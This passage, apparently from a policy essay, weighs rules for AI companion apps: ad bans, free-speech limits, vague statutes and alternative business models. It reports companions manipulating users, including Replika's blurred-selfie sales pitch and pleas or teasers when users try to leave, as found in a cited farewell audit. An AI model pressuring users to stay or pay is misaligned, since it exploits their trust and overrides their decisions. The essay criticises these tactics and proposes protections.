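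Figueroa proposes a weaker and a stronger restriction on advertising. In his article's abstract, he proposes prohibiting "undisclosed promotional content", a rule that a company could satisfy by adding the word "sponsored". Later he calls for conversations to stay free of any advertising embedded in the dialogue or attributed to the companion's persona. The stronger version is more consistent with his argument. If knowing that a companion is software doesn't stop people from responding to its warmth, a small label probably won't stop them from trusting its recommendations.

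It is less clear how the ban would apply to a companion that promotes its own paid features. Figueroa cites the researcher Claire Boine, who received Replika's blurred-selfie sales pitch after 16 messages, even though she had set the app to friendship mode. No outside advertiser was involved, so a ban limited to third-party products would miss the kind of selling that users have reported. The rule should also cover subscriptions, gifts and coins when the companion promotes them.

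Even the stronger version of the ban would leave much of the commercial motive in place. Figueroa acknowledges that companion apps have not yet fully adopted advertising inside conversations, although general-purpose chatbots have begun to experiment with ads. Character.AI and HiWaifu already show ads around the chat. Those ads would remain legal, and the companies earn more from them when conversations run longer, whether or not the companion mentions a product. The ban is still worth having, because it is easier to stop a practice before companies depend on the income.

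### Free speech and paternalism

In the United States, stronger rules would have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts usually accept laws that make companies disclose plain facts about their products, but they are much more suspicious of laws that forbid particular content, such as a ban on "excessive praise" or simulated loneliness.

Emotional manipulation is harder to regulate when it is part of fiction. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that games deserve the same protection as books. A writer on Character.AI could argue that a jealous vampire character deserves that protection too, and companies might add that users have a right to receive such stories.

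Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, the judge in the Garcia case declined, at that early stage, to hold that it did, and the case settled before the court could give a fuller answer. States also have a good argument that some of these tactics are sales techniques. Commercial speech gets weaker protection, or none if it is misleading. This argument would help defend a ban on blurred pictures behind a paywall more than a ban on a sad goodbye.

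Vague wording adds to the risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* identifies "inappropriate emotional dependence" as an unclear term in Connecticut's law. A cautious company might respond by making its companions cold to any teenager who seems upset. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that Washington's definition of a companion could cover many ordinary company chatbots as they become more conversational.

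Others object that adults should decide for themselves how to spend their time. This is a strong objection to a general ban on affectionate companions, which many users value and few seem to regret. It is much weaker against a rule about how companions respond when users say goodbye, because those users have already decided to leave and the companion only has to respect that decision.

A rule for adults could therefore be narrow. When a user says they are leaving, the companion would have to let the conversation end, without a plea, a teaser or an offer. Users who enjoy a clingy character could turn this restriction off in the settings. The rule would cover cheerful teasers as well as sad pleas, so the state wouldn't have to decide which emotions a chatbot may express. A court might still treat it as a restriction on speech, but it would be easier to defend than Washington's list.

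To protect only minors, a company has to know which users are minors, so adults may have to prove their age to an app that also stores their most private conversations. A rule that applied to everyone would not need age checks.

### Would a different business model help?

Changing how companies earn money might work better than banning tactics one at a time. One option is the public benefit corporation. In the farewell audit, Flourish, which has this legal form, never tried to stop users from leaving. But the form guarantees little. Delaware law requires directors to balance shareholders' interests against the company's stated purpose, and only shareholders, not users, can sue if they fail to. OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT a few months later.

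A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. xAI started as one and dropped the designation in 2024, the year before it launched Grok's companions.

Flat fees remove the reward for each extra minute of use, but this may not be enough to prevent manipulation. In the farewell audit, Replika had no advertising but responded manipulatively to more goodbyes than Chai, which had ads. A subscription business still needs customers to renew, and attachment gives them a good reason to do so.

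A lifetime subscription also removes that motive, because the company already has the money. The company then has a reason to spend as little as possible on the customer. A lifetime subscription to Replika didn't protect buyers from the 2023 update.

Health insurers or employers could pay instead, on condition that the chatbot improves people's wellbeing. This would align the company's income with the user's interests better than any of the other arrangements, at least if the payer measured the right thing. But insurers are unlikely to pay for romantic companions, and the arrangement is hard to sustain. Woebot Health, which offered a therapy chatbot through employers and health systems, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of getting approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

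Nobody has tested these models properly. A good test would give two groups of users the same companion, with a different team running it for each group. One team would be rewarded for engagement and the other for users' wellbeing six months later. Researchers would then compare what the two companions said when users tried to leave.
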